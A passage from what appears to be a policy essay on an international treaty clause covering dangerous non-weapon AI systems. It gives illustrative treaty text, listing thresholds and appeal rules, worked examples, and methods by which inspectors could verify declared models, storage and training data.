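| Emergency listing | The exception becomes the normal route | Most listings start as emergencies |
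| Classified evidence | A government passes off a weak claim as a secret | The technical body repeatedly fails to reproduce the danger |
| Research and defence | Armies and companies move ordinary projects into exempt facilities | Exempt facilities multiply while inspections do not |
| Appeal | Owners use it to gain time, or the panel approves everything | Downloads rise during appeals, or no appeal ever succeeds |
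| Expiry and removal | Listings lapse by accident, or nothing ever leaves the list | Entries end without a decision, or the list only grows |

### An illustrative clause

The following text is illustrative and not quoted from any treaty. Negotiators would have to settle its numbers, and a separate annex would describe the attack scenarios it mentions. Part A of its Schedule covers systems that only licensed facilities may hold, and Part B covers systems that people may use under controls.

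> **Other dangerous AI systems (illustrative text)**
>
> 1. *General rule.* No Party shall develop, acquire, keep, transfer or use an AI system in order to cause severe harm, or help anyone to do so. Each Party shall make such conduct a crime. This rule applies whether or not the Schedule lists the system.
>
> 2. *Severity.* "Severe harm" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries among the civilians of any State, or more than $1 billion of damage to civilian property and services at 2026 prices, from one event or a connected series of events. "Mass harm" means more than 10,000 civilian deaths from such events.
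>
> 3. *Part B.* The Technical Body shall list a system in Part B if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the system would raise the chance of severe harm by at least 5 percentage points in a scenario in the Annex. It shall assess the system without its safeguards and with other tools that the attackers could obtain, and compare the result with what the attackers could do without the system or any AI substitute for it. Holders of a Part B system shall not publish the model, and shall store it securely, check its users and report thefts.
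>
> 4. *Part A.* The Technical Body may propose a system for Part A if it has itself checked the evidence and found it clear and convincing that the system meets the same test for mass harm and has little or no peaceful use. Only licensed facilities that are open to inspection may keep a Part A system, for research, medicine or protection.
>
> 5. *Designation.* Any Party or the Director-General may propose a listing. The Technical Body shall publish a reasoned finding within 60 days. A Part B listing takes effect 30 days later unless a majority of the Parties votes against it. A Part A listing requires a two-thirds vote in favour. A listing may cover a family of systems and includes modified copies.
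>
> 6. *Emergencies.* If delay would let copies spread, the Director-General may list a system in Part B immediately for up to 90 days, but only once on the same evidence.
>
> 7. *Appeal and review.* A developer or its government may appeal to an independent panel, which shall decide within 60 days. The listing continues in the meantime. The Technical Body shall review every listing after three years and remove any system that no longer meets the test. If it does not complete the review within a further year, the listing ends.
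>
> 8. *Weapons.* This Article does not apply to weapons, their targeting functions or nuclear command. It applies to all other AI systems that armed forces hold.

The general rule depends on what a person intends, so it applies from the first day and needs no forecast. Relying on intent should also satisfy courts that require clear criminal laws. A researcher who builds a protein program for vaccines commits no crime under paragraph 1 and has duties under paragraph 3 only after a public listing.

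Paragraph 3 compares an attacker who has every available tool with one who lacks only the system and its substitutes. If the second attacker had no AI at all, a spam filter would appear dangerous, because the first attacker's other AI tools would account for the difference. Removing the substitutes along with the system prevents a developer from escaping coverage because a rival has already released an equally dangerous program.

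| System | General rule | Listing | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Applies to anyone who uses it to plan an attack | Part B if it meets the 5-point test, but not Part A, because vaccine makers use it | Secure storage and user checks, which come too late for public copies |
| Chemical generator | Applies in the same way, alongside the Chemical Weapons Convention | Uncertain, because nobody has measured how much it helps | No further duties until a review |
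| Image-analysis tool that finds missile launchers | Does not apply to its targeting function | None | Rival states must negotiate a separate limit |
| General model with strong cyber skills | Applies to anyone who uses it for a destructive attack on civilians | Probably Part B, because of financial damage | The developer checks users and does not publish the model |
| Spam filter | Applies in theory | None | Nothing changes |

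The clause improves on the main weaknesses of Miotti's wording, over-inclusion and imprecision, but only if the annex is well drafted. Part B could list dozens of biological tools if the scenario assumes well-funded attackers who already have a laboratory, and might list none if it assumes untrained attackers. Governments would therefore fight over the annex, but it is better for them to do so before anyone is accused of a breach.

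The effect on general cyber models would be the most controversial. Open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber tests, so a ban on publishing Part B models could soon stop companies from releasing their best models openly. Many researchers and smaller countries depend on open models, and they would ask why a treaty clause about other dangerous systems should have that effect. A drafter could raise the financial threshold, or let developers publish a model once defenders have had time to fix the flaws it could exploit.

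The 5-point test may also be too high a bar for some attacks, which might be so destructive that an increase of one point would matter. But testers could not reliably detect so small a change. If 100 teams tried a task with a program and 100 without it, a difference between success rates of 11% and 10% could easily be due to chance. Detecting even a 5-point difference would usually require several hundred teams in each group. The technical body would therefore have to combine smaller trials with expert judgement, which is why paragraph 3 requires reasonable grounds rather than proof.

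### What inspectors could verify

No inspectorate could confirm that a country has declared every model like the protein program. A good gaming graphics card could train one in about four months, and the largest chip cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could train about 5,000 in a year. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate.

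Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base much of their approach on tracking AI chips and checking that data centres are not doing large training runs. This suits agreements about the biggest models but would be of little use here. Surprise inspections would not help much either, because the MIRI draft gives a state up to 24 hours to open a suspected site, which is enough time to hide a file.

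Inspectors could still check declared work, and a model's small size would sometimes help them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verifiers rerun part of a declared computation to see whether the developer described it honestly. For a very large model, this requires a data centre that both sides trust. For the protein program, inspectors could repeat the whole training run on one rented chip for perhaps $100. If their copy was much worse at designing toxins than the laboratory's model, the laboratory had probably used data that it did not declare. Small differences would prove nothing, because repeating the same training run rarely produces an identical model.

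They could also verify how a laboratory stores a listed model by examining access logs, testing storage security and interviewing staff. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre, so that monitors can see every use. This works for a new model if all copies are inside the centre, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

Data may be easier to control than computing power. The most sensitive training data would come from experiments on dangerous viruses, which need specialised laboratories that many governments already license. A treaty could require those laboratories to record who receives their results. Suppliers of synthetic DNA and chemical ingredients could also report suspicious orders, which would catch some attackers whose software nobody had noticed.

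People are another source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim, but small projects have fewer people who might talk. If each person in a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a report that year would be almost certain in a project of 500 people but only about 10% likely in a project of five.

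A treaty can therefore require each government to license the relevant laboratories, inspect them, investigate reports and prosecute people who break the rules, all of which other parties can check. If a listed model leaked, they could ask for the laboratory's inspection records to see whether the government had done its job. The treaty should not make governments promise that dangerous small models will never exist on their territory, because nobody could tell whether they had kept that promise.
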